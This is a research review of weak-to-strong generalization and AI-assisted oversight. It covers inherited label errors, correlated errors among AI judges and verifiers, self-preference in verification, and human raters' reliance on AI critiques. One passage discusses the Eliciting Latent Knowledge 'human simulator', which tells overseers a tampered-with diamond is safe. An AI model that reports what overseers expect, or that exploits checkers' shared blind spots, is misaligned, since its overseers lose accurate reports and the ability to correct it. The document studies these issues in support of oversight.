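A student can't always copy a supervisor's systematic errors. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) argue that a student improves on its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors. Suppose a supervisor passes a few faulty path checks but correctly rejects many that are nearly identical. A student that treats similar programs alike can't learn to pass the few faulty checks without also passing the ones the supervisor rejected, so it does better to ignore the wrong labels.

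This holds only if the student cannot fit the mistakes. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives conditions under which a strong model can fit almost any weak labels nearly perfectly. But a student can memorise wrong labels on its training items without repeating the pattern of errors on other items.

Li and Cai make the distinction exact for a simple kind of student, a linear model that predicts numbers and learns by minimising squared error. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, e∥, and a part that it can't, e⊥. In the basic case:

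supervisor's error = ‖e∥‖² + ‖e⊥‖²

student's error = A + ‖e∥‖²

The double bars denote the size of each part, and A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits all of e∥ and none of e⊥, so it beats its supervisor when ‖e⊥‖² is larger than A.

A less accurate supervisor can produce a more accurate student. Suppose A is 1. If a supervisor has a total error of 10 but the student can represent only 1 of it, the student's error is 2. If the supervisor's total error is 4 and the student can represent all of it, the student's error is 5.

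In Li and Cai's synthetic tests, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. They leave open how often this happens with real supervisors. They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can, in general, reveal which supervisor is better for a student, because two situations can look identical without correct labels and still require opposite choices.

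Other theoretical work describes systematic errors that a student can correct. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student can improve on its supervisor even when most of the supervisor's error is bias, the part that would remain after averaging over many training sets. In some cases the student learns at the best possible rate even though the supervisor's error never shrinks with more data. Moniri and Hassani (2025) study a model in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in which the student learns the easy features of a task from its supervisor and supplies the hard ones from its own earlier training. Both results concern simplified models, but they give reason to doubt that a student must inherit every systematic error.

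Random errors are harmless only if the student has enough labels to average them out and doesn't train on them for too long. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) trained a student on artificial data with three different numbers of weak labels. With 75 labels, the student fitted all of them and did about as well as its supervisor on new items. With 2,000, it beat the supervisor. With 20,000, it beat the supervisor early on and then got worse as training continued.

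### When the supervisor is consistently biased

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) prove in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* that a biased supervisor limits what ordinary fine-tuning can achieve. In one of their examples, a small model, Falcon-7B, supervised a stronger one, GPT-3.5, in learning to talk like a pirate. Falcon got the style right but the facts wrong. One of its answers named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman. After fine-tuning on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 talked like a pirate but could no longer answer a simple request for words that rhyme with "instruct".

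In their mathematical version, the strong model starts as a mixture of several ways of responding, and training should pick out one of them. Each is a linear function of the input, all are the same size and unrelated to one another, and the desired one is already in the mixture. The student fits the weak labels, with a penalty of strength η for moving away from the original model. If b_w is the supervisor's bias and b_s is the original strong model's bias, then:

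student's expected error ≥ (1/(1+η))² × b_w² + (η/(1+η))² × b_s² + a term that is never negative

With no penalty (η = 0), the error is at least the supervisor's squared bias. With a very large penalty, it is close to or above the original model's squared bias. With η = 1, it is at least a quarter of each of these squared biases. The student can therefore improve on its supervisor, as it did in Burns and colleagues' experiments, but it can't remove the error completely, however many labels it has. If the supervisor's labels contain only random noise, an unpenalised student has no such bias, though it needs more labels than it would if they were correct.

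Somerstep and colleagues propose refining the labels before training on them. They put some of the supervisor's answers in the strong model's prompt as examples and have that model answer each training question again. GPT-3.5 picked up the pirate style from the examples and correctly named Paul Newman. This works because the strong model can already answer correctly, so it is less promising for questions that the strong model also gets wrong. In a similar framework, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that neither training on weak labels nor refining them reliably removes the bias. The alternative it proposes is impractical.

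A bias can also affect some groups of items more than others. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The weak supervisor learns from a set in which a small fraction of the animals are in unusual surroundings, then labels a second set for the student. If that fraction is the same in both sets, the student always outperforms its supervisor once it has enough labels. If the fractions differ, the student may not outperform it even with unlimited labels, and the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

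Raters could have the same problem if they learned to review ordinary programs and then had to label a lot of unusual file-handling code. Liu and colleagues improved results by training the student a second time on the items it was most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when conditions change in this way.

### Keeping only the labels a supervisor is sure of

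Another way to reduce copying is to discard doubtful labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had a small Llama 3 model answer each maths question ten times. They kept a question only if enough of the answers agreed, and used the most common answer as the label. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the PGR of the large Llama 3 student from 7% to 99%.

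Accuracy rose much less, from 75.2% to 80.3%. Those figures imply that only about 5.6 percentage points separated the small model from the large one trained on correct answers, so a modest improvement could close nearly the whole gap. The method also helped on harder maths problems and with a second family of models, DeepSeek. Burns and colleagues had less success with a related method, which kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. It helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were.

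Strict filtering tends to discard harder questions, because a weak supervisor is most consistent on easy ones. In the set of harder problems, the strictest filter cut the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale and reduced the share of counting and probability questions from 10.8% to 4.3%. Beyond a certain point, student performance fell even though the labels kept getting more accurate. Shi and colleagues therefore had the newly trained student answer the discarded questions, kept its most consistent answers, and retrained the original strong model on the larger set. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 81.5%.

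A consistency filter, like averaging repeated verdicts, keeps the mistakes that a supervisor makes nearly every time. The filtered labels therefore contain fewer errors, but the errors that remain are more consistent.

### What assistance may do to the remaining errors

AI assistance could have a similar effect. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which gave the supervisor an assistant.

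In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, assistance made the labels more accurate but the student less accurate. That example assumed the student follows the majority verdict for each type of program. The probe trained on the 300-feature supervisor's labels similarly discarded the random errors and kept the predictable ones. If other students do the same, they could lose accuracy when assistance replaces many random errors with a smaller number of predictable ones.

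An assistant could also make label errors harder for a student to learn. Raters who try only simple inputs will all miss the same faulty path check, and a student can easily learn that pattern. An assistant that points out the flaw would remove that predictable error and might leave only scattered ones. So it matters whether the errors an assistant adds are easier to predict than the ones it removes.

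To test whether assistance makes the remaining label errors more predictable, researchers could use a sample of programs whose correct labels are known. They would train a model to predict from each program whether its label is wrong, once for the assisted labels and once for the unassisted ones, and compare how well it predicts the errors in each set. This model should resemble the student, because models may differ in which errors they can represent.

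### Whether a better-equipped supervisor is harder to imitate

Another argument is that assistance should make a supervisor harder to copy. It draws on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what its security camera will show. Developers train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room, using people's answers as labels.

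The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which reports what the AI system has worked out about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers whenever people can see what has happened. But if a thief makes the camera show a fake diamond, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe. And if people make mistakes in the training labels, the simulator will match those labels better than the translator, so training will favour it.

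Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider penalising reporters that use a lot of computation. To predict a person's answer, the simulator has to work through that person's whole picture of the world, while the translator can look up something the AI system has already calculated. It seems to follow that a better-equipped supervisor should take more computation to simulate. A rater with a good assistant considers more possible flaws, and a student would have to consider them too to predict the rater's verdict. Judging the program correctly might then take less computation than predicting the verdict.

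They also explain how the penalty could fail. Simulating a person may take a roughly fixed amount of computation, while translating takes more as the AI system grows in size and complexity. A simulator can also sometimes take a shortcut. If the thief has already tampered with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice, the simulator can predict what people will believe before it is clear whether the theft will happen.

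Assistance may not keep up with the AI system either, because an assistant that could teach people everything the system has learned might cost far more to train than the system itself. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the same research group, also discusses cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator.

The argument that label errors are hard for a student to predict is weakest when the assistant is a copy of the student, because the student can already produce the assistant's verdict. If the supervisor always defers, the student can match the labels by giving the answer it would have given anyway, without simulating a person. The labels become harder to predict only where the supervisor overrules the assistant and so contributes its own judgment.

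As an assistant, the copy might run the program or write several pages of analysis, whereas the student, as a classifier, has to give its verdict immediately. But the student can reproduce the errors in that analysis without repeating it. If the errors all fall on one type of path check, the student only has to recognise that check, just as the students in the experiment by Burns and colleagues only had to recognise which items were longest.

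### Errors the student already had

If the assistant and the student started as the same model, some of the wrong labels will match the answers the student would have given before training. The student didn't learn those errors from the labels.

| Student's verdict before training | Label | What training tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Preserve the right verdict |
| Right | Wrong | Teach the student an error |
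| Wrong | Right | Correct the student's error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Confirm the student's error |

Suppose supervisors wrongly pass 70 faulty programs, and the trained student passes 60 of the same ones. If the student would have passed 50 of those 60 before training, it has learned only ten of the errors. Measures of agreement between student and supervisor count all 60, so researchers have to record the student's verdicts before training to separate the errors it learned from those it would have made anyway.

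Confirmed errors still matter, because a correct label might have fixed them. Training a second copy of the student on correct labels would show how many it would have fixed. An error that both copies make probably comes from a limit of the model, whereas an error that only the first copy makes is due to the wrong labels, which either introduced it or left it uncorrected.

The remedies for learned errors don't work as well for confirmed ones. The confidence loss strengthens the student's own answer, which helps when the student is right and the label is wrong. When both are wrong, it pushes the student further towards the wrong answer, and when only the student is wrong, it makes the student less likely to learn the correct label. Burns and colleagues got their best results with students far stronger than their supervisors, and those students' own predictions were usually worth trusting.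 Refining the labels, as Somerstep and colleagues suggest, has the same weakness, because the strong model writes the new labels and can repeat its own mistakes in them.

An assistant unlike the student would confirm fewer of the student's errors, though it might teach the student some new ones. How much developers could gain by choosing a different model depends on how often models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests whether similarity between a supervisor and a student predicts how much the student improves.

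## How often AI models share and overlook the same mistakes

An assistant is unlikely to correct an error it shares with the supervisor, and a second critic adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first. Shared errors are harder to measure than accuracy, because two models that are usually right will agree on most items even if their mistakes are unrelated.

### Agreement that comes from accuracy

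Suppose two models with unrelated mistakes each judge 900 of 1,000 programs correctly. By chance, both will be right on about 810 programs and both wrong on about 10, so their results will match on about 82% of the programs. Two less accurate models can have much more closely related mistakes and still match less often, as in the second row of this invented example.

| Pair of models | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Same result | Same result expected by chance | Overlap beyond chance |
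|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, unrelated errors | 810 | 180 | 10 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 60% accurate, related errors | 480 | 240 | 280 | 76% | 52% | 0.50 |
| 90% accurate, related errors | 860 | 80 | 60 | 92% | 82% | 0.56 |

The last column removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

overlap beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

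This measure is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail together. Many studies instead report the correlation between the two models' errors, which has the same value when the models are equally accurate.

Both measures treat two wrong answers as a match even if the answers differ. On multiple-choice questions, researchers can also count how often two wrong models choose the same wrong answer. That count doesn't help when models give verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", because two wrong verdicts on the same item are always identical.

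### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

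More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In the Helm regression, agreement on questions that both models got wrong was about 14 percentage points higher when each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they came from the same company. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared base architecture 8. Company names are an imperfect guide to which models will agree. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on over 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

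Some shared errors come from mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, apparently because the questions were flawed. As models improve, faulty answer keys account for more of their remaining "errors".

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark another's. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

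### Similar judges and similar students

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a more detailed measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The chance level, c_exp, is the same figure for two unrelated models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real ones and divide the rest evenly among the wrong options. CAPA therefore distinguishes models that give the same wrong answer from models that give different ones, and it changes little when models differ only on which of two nearly tied answers is ahead. If one model splits 51% to 49% between two answers and the other splits 49% to 51%, c_obs is almost the same as if both had split 51% to 49%.

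In the first experiment, nine AI judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice versions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

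The second experiment trained students on a weak supervisor's labels, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Students gained more when their mistakes before training differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but only −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. The students also correctly answered 42% of the items that the supervisor got right and the strong model got wrong even after training on correct labels. This suggests that they had learned something from the supervisor that correct labels had not taught the strong model. These results give some support for choosing an assistant unlike the student, though the supervisors in this experiment had no assistant.

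The researchers also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. All of these results are correlations, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

### Models that check their own answers

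If a developer uses the student or a closely related model as the assistant, the assistant will be criticising answers much like its own. In a study of 37 models and nine benchmarks, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in their family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

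Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of checking by subtracting the solver's original accuracy from the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. They were also larger for mathematics and logic problems than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

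A strong model's mistakes might be more convincing to any verifier. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this in its analysis, and for some verifiers being more lenient in general. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them.

All six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A verifier that would otherwise accept a wrong answer half the time would accept it 70% to 90% of the time if the answer was its own.

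Overall, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. A narrower test worked better. The model named a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, and a fresh copy of the model looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers, but it also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones.

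The 71% figure probably doesn't apply to strong models reviewing code. Five of the models wrongly accepted answers less often on general images than on medical ones, by 22 to 34 percentage points.

### What a second reviewer finds

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models.

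Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7%). Of those 85, both reviewers found 35, only Claude found 21 and only GPT-5.4 found 29. Both missed the other 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54, so the two models tended to overlook the same errors, though each also found many that the other missed.

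The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. In that run, it found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The comparison also came from one of the more favourable runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The automatic scoring could also credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the problem.

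A different model also raises false alarms of its own. By Song's rough keyword count, about 9% of the false alarms from the GPT and Gemini reviewers reflected their own training, and most of these wrongly claimed that a feature or tool did not exist. A supervisor who believed one of these claims would introduce an error.

A second model can also flag doubtful answers without writing a review. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used a second model to measure how improbable the wording of the first model's answer was. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, this signal ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model did not need to be larger, as long as it came from another family. On some trivia questions, though, the first model's own uncertainty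 worked better. The method is also unlikely to flag an error to which both models assign a high probability.

### Why more checks reach a ceiling

Because one critique can miss a flaw, a developer could ask for several and accept an answer only if it passes all of them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out what happens when those checks tend to miss the same flaws.

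Let α be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. If α is the same for every wrong answer and the checks are independent, the fraction of wrong answers that pass k checks is α^k. If α is 0.3, only 0.24% pass five checks.

Han lets α vary from one answer to another. An obvious mistake has a low α, while one that the checkers tend to miss has an α near 1. The first check removes mostly obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are harder to catch and the second check removes a smaller share. The fraction that survives k checks is the average of α^k, which is larger than the average α raised to the power k.

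Suppose a model gives 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, and the checks accept every right answer. Fifty of the wrong answers fall in a blind spot and always pass. The other 450 each have a two-in-nine chance of passing each check, so the average α is still 0.3.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers left if α is always 0.3 | Wrong answers left with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
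| 2 | 45 | 72 |
| 3 | 14 | 55 |
| 5 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 |

A developer who tried only one check could not tell the two cases apart. In general, if p is the fraction of answers that were right at the start and B is the fraction of wrong answers that always pass, the accuracy of the accepted answers can't exceed:

p / (p + (1 − p) × B)

In the example this is 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%, however many checks the developer adds.

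Extra checks can even lower accuracy, because they also reject right answers. In one of Han's examples, the accuracy of the accepted answers rises to 78.7% after five checks but falls to 62.3% after twenty. By then, most of the remaining wrong answers are ones that nearly always pass, while few right answers pass so reliably. Han has tested the theory only on simulated data. Han recommends changing the kind of check. For example, if every critic overlooks the file function's faulty path check, running the function on "/safedir_private/keys.txt" will still expose it.

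Panels of AI models have common blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, but those people disagreed on many items, so some of the errors are debatable.

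A standard formula converts the average error correlation, ρ, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.391, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

The average correlation between pairs of models' errors doesn't determine how often all the models fail on the same question. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair has exactly one error in common. If that error is on a different question for each pair, at least one model is right on every question, but if it is on the same question for every pair, all three models get that question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared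 with the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs.

### Choosing an assistant from another family

Four comparisons of error correlations suggest that choosing an assistant from a different model family often reduces shared mistakes only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels, found the largest difference between correlations within and across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found almost no difference among leading models choosing the better of two replies.

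| Comparison | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, better of two replies | 0.40 | 0.42 |

In the last comparison, GPT, Claude and Grok models were each 91% to 93% accurate, but pairs of them were wrong on the same item 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Adjusting for how hard each item was for weaker models barely changed the average correlation between the leading models' errors.

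Pairing a leading model with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were only about 66% accurate, and an assistant that makes unusual errors is still a poor choice if it makes too many. A panel that combined the small models with six leading ones scored 91.5%, while GPT, Claude and Grok together scored 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%.

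Using a model from another family is still a sensible default for checking a model's answers. It avoids the extra tolerance that Jin and colleagues measured in models for their own errors. Lu and colleagues also found larger gains from it, even though models from different families share many errors.

None of these experiments shows how a human supervisor would respond, and only *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* trained a student on a supervisor's labels. In most of them, the models worked alone. After reading another model's argument, a critic might notice a flaw it had overlooked or abandon a correct view, so the overlap in two models' benchmark errors doesn't determine how often both will end up wrong in a debate.

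Benchmark questions may also differ from the items a particular supervisor finds hard. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, the assisted labels contained 20 more errors when the assistant shared 90 of the supervisor's mistakes than when it shared 40.

An assistant less similar to the supervisor also gives bad advice on more of the programs that the supervisor would have got right. So if two assistants are equally accurate and the supervisor trusts them equally, the less similar one is better only when the supervisor follows good advice more often than bad. To find out which assistant shares fewer errors with the supervisor, a developer needs a sample of the supervisor's own unassisted mistakes, because comparing the assistants with each other on a benchmark would not show this.

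## Experiments with human raters who see AI critiques, explanations or suggested labels

An assistant's effect on label quality depends on whether people accept its good advice and reject its bad advice, which researchers can measure only with human raters. The earliest experiments tested critiques and mostly counted the flaws people found. This count is a better measure of the mistakes a critique removes than of the mistakes it adds.

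### Critiques of summaries and code

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries of stories, Wikipedia articles and other texts. One group of raters saw eight critiques with each summary, and a control group saw none. In model-written summaries, the group with critiques found 50% more flaws. But a rater who believes every plausible criticism will also report more flaws. A better test used summaries in which people had planted a subtle but important flaw. Raters spotted the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them.

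The task was fairly easy, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary. The critiques were also incomplete. The models were better at predicting whether an answer was flawed than at writing a critique that explained the flaw, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. A model's critiques can therefore omit a flaw even when the model would rate the answer as flawed.

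For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues used two sets of programs with known bugs. For one set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and recorded their changes. In one example, a function should create several separate lists, but the edited version returns the same list several times, so a change to one appears in all of them. The contractors ran an AI critic on each edited program and tried to find bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

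The other set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a human rater had caught during ordinary labelling. Natural bugs are more typical of what a supervisor sees, but people find them easier to spot. Because the set includes only bugs that raters caught, it leaves out the natural bugs they missed, which are the ones a supervisor most needs an assistant to find.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about fifty minutes per program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs they preferred them 63% of the time, although OpenAI's accounts differ on whether people or ChatGPT wrote the competing critiques.

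When CriticGPT drafted the review, contractors produced more comprehensive reviews than they did alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors did reduce false alarms. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, and the joint reviews fell in between. This fits the earlier argument that people can test an objection more easily than they can notice a missing one.

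### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug and also more likely to invent one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search procedure. It makes CriticGPT quote passages of the program and comment on each, generates 28 critiques in total, and keeps the one with the highest score:

score = reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

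A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more false claims. The standard setting produced about four comments per program. Nobody knows which setting leads to the best training labels. Finding out would have required OpenAI to collect a separate set of labels and train a separate model for each setting, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

Researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critique reported a problem, a second rater who read it rated the answer substantially lower 24% of the time. Second raters who saw no critique did so 6% of the time.

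The difference probably overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. There was also no ground truth, so some of the lower ratings may have been mistakes caused by the critique. According to OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading about flaws that the model invented.

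McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in the labels could make the trained model worse. Their main experiments measured the quality of reviews, so they don't show how many final labels improved.

The same announcement reported that OpenAI was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its labelling for RLHF. It did not say how many labels critics had influenced or compare models trained with and without such labels.

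### Suggested labels and circular evaluation

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggested labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and over 7,000 annotations. The annotators read excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston and chose which themes applied. The themes for the New York conversations, which were about health and vaccination, included "mistrust or skepticism" and "not wanting to get the virus".

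Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw no suggestions, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 as plain text, as text that disclosed its AI origin, or as options already highlighted. In the New York set, the overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's suggestions was 40% when annotators hadn't seen the suggestions and 81% to 87% when they had. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of labels without the suggestions and on up to 38% with them.

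Annotators gave the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data to only four of the 200 excerpts without assistance, but to 19 with text suggestions. This made one of the rarest motives one of the more common ones, which changed what a reader would conclude from the labels. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster.

The choice of themes is subjective, so the experiment cannot show whether the assisted labels were worse. GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that annotators had carelessly skipped. But the assisted labels were clearly a poor way to evaluate GPT-4. Schroeder and colleagues calculated its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels in the reference set or adds labels that are not in it. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. In a separate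 condition, Llama 3.1 supplied the suggestions, and its score rose from 0.44 against unassisted labels to 0.79 against assisted ones.

Neither model had improved. The suggestions had moved the reference labels towards the model's answers, so the evaluation partly compared each model with itself. A second AI model would not have been an independent check, because Llama's labels agreed more with GPT-4's (0.62) than with people's.

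The earlier example of 1,000 programs shows how large this effect can be even when assistance makes the labels more accurate. The assistant is right on 900 programs. It agrees with 780 of the supervisor's unassisted labels and 954 of the assisted ones. A developer who used the supervisor's labels as the reference would therefore measure the assistant's accuracy as 78% with the unassisted labels and 95.4% with the assisted ones, although its true accuracy is 90%.

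A student's test scores can mislead in the same way. If developers test a student on labels from the same assisted supervisors who labelled its training data, every inherited error counts as correct. Only reference answers that the assistant has not influenced can expose those errors.

### Experts who see planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) deliberately showed experts some wrong scores from an AI judge. The judge scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, topic coverage and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without the AI's help. They then saw its scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away, and a check confirmed that experts could verify 26 of these errors from the video.

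Experts disagreed with planted errors 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, which suggests moderate mistakes are the most likely to be missed.

Yet the planted errors rarely made ratings worse. Experts faced a planted error in 312 ratings and revised 21% of them. Of those revisions, 17% moved towards the planted score and away from the reference, which is about 11 ratings, or 3.5% of the 312. By comparison, when the AI's score was correct, experts made a helpful revision in 16% of ratings. Experts mostly kept the score they had already given, so failing to notice bad advice did not usually lead to a bad label.

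The evidence that the AI's real advice helped is weaker. Where the researchers had planted no errors, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, which creates a circularity like the one in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. With reference scores based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Also, no group rated the videos a second time without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking another look.

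Agreement among the experts also rose, from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence of a benefit, but people who see the same advice tend to agree more even if it is wrong, as the annotators in New York did.

In one case, the AI caught an error that all twelve experts missed. A biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and the experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Adding more of the same raters would not have corrected that label.

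### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Judging teaching videos is partly subjective, so experiments with clear right answers give a better measure of how people respond to good and bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right. Si and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2023, finding that language models help people verify claims "except when they are convincingly wrong", as their paper's title puts it.

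More recent experiments have tested different kinds of explanation:

- Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with an AI answer that was wrong half the time. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace (the working it wrote before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.
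- *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and compared AI explanations with the AI's answer alone.
- Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure.
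- Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. They tested nine forms of assistance, including one that showed only search results and quotations from web pages.

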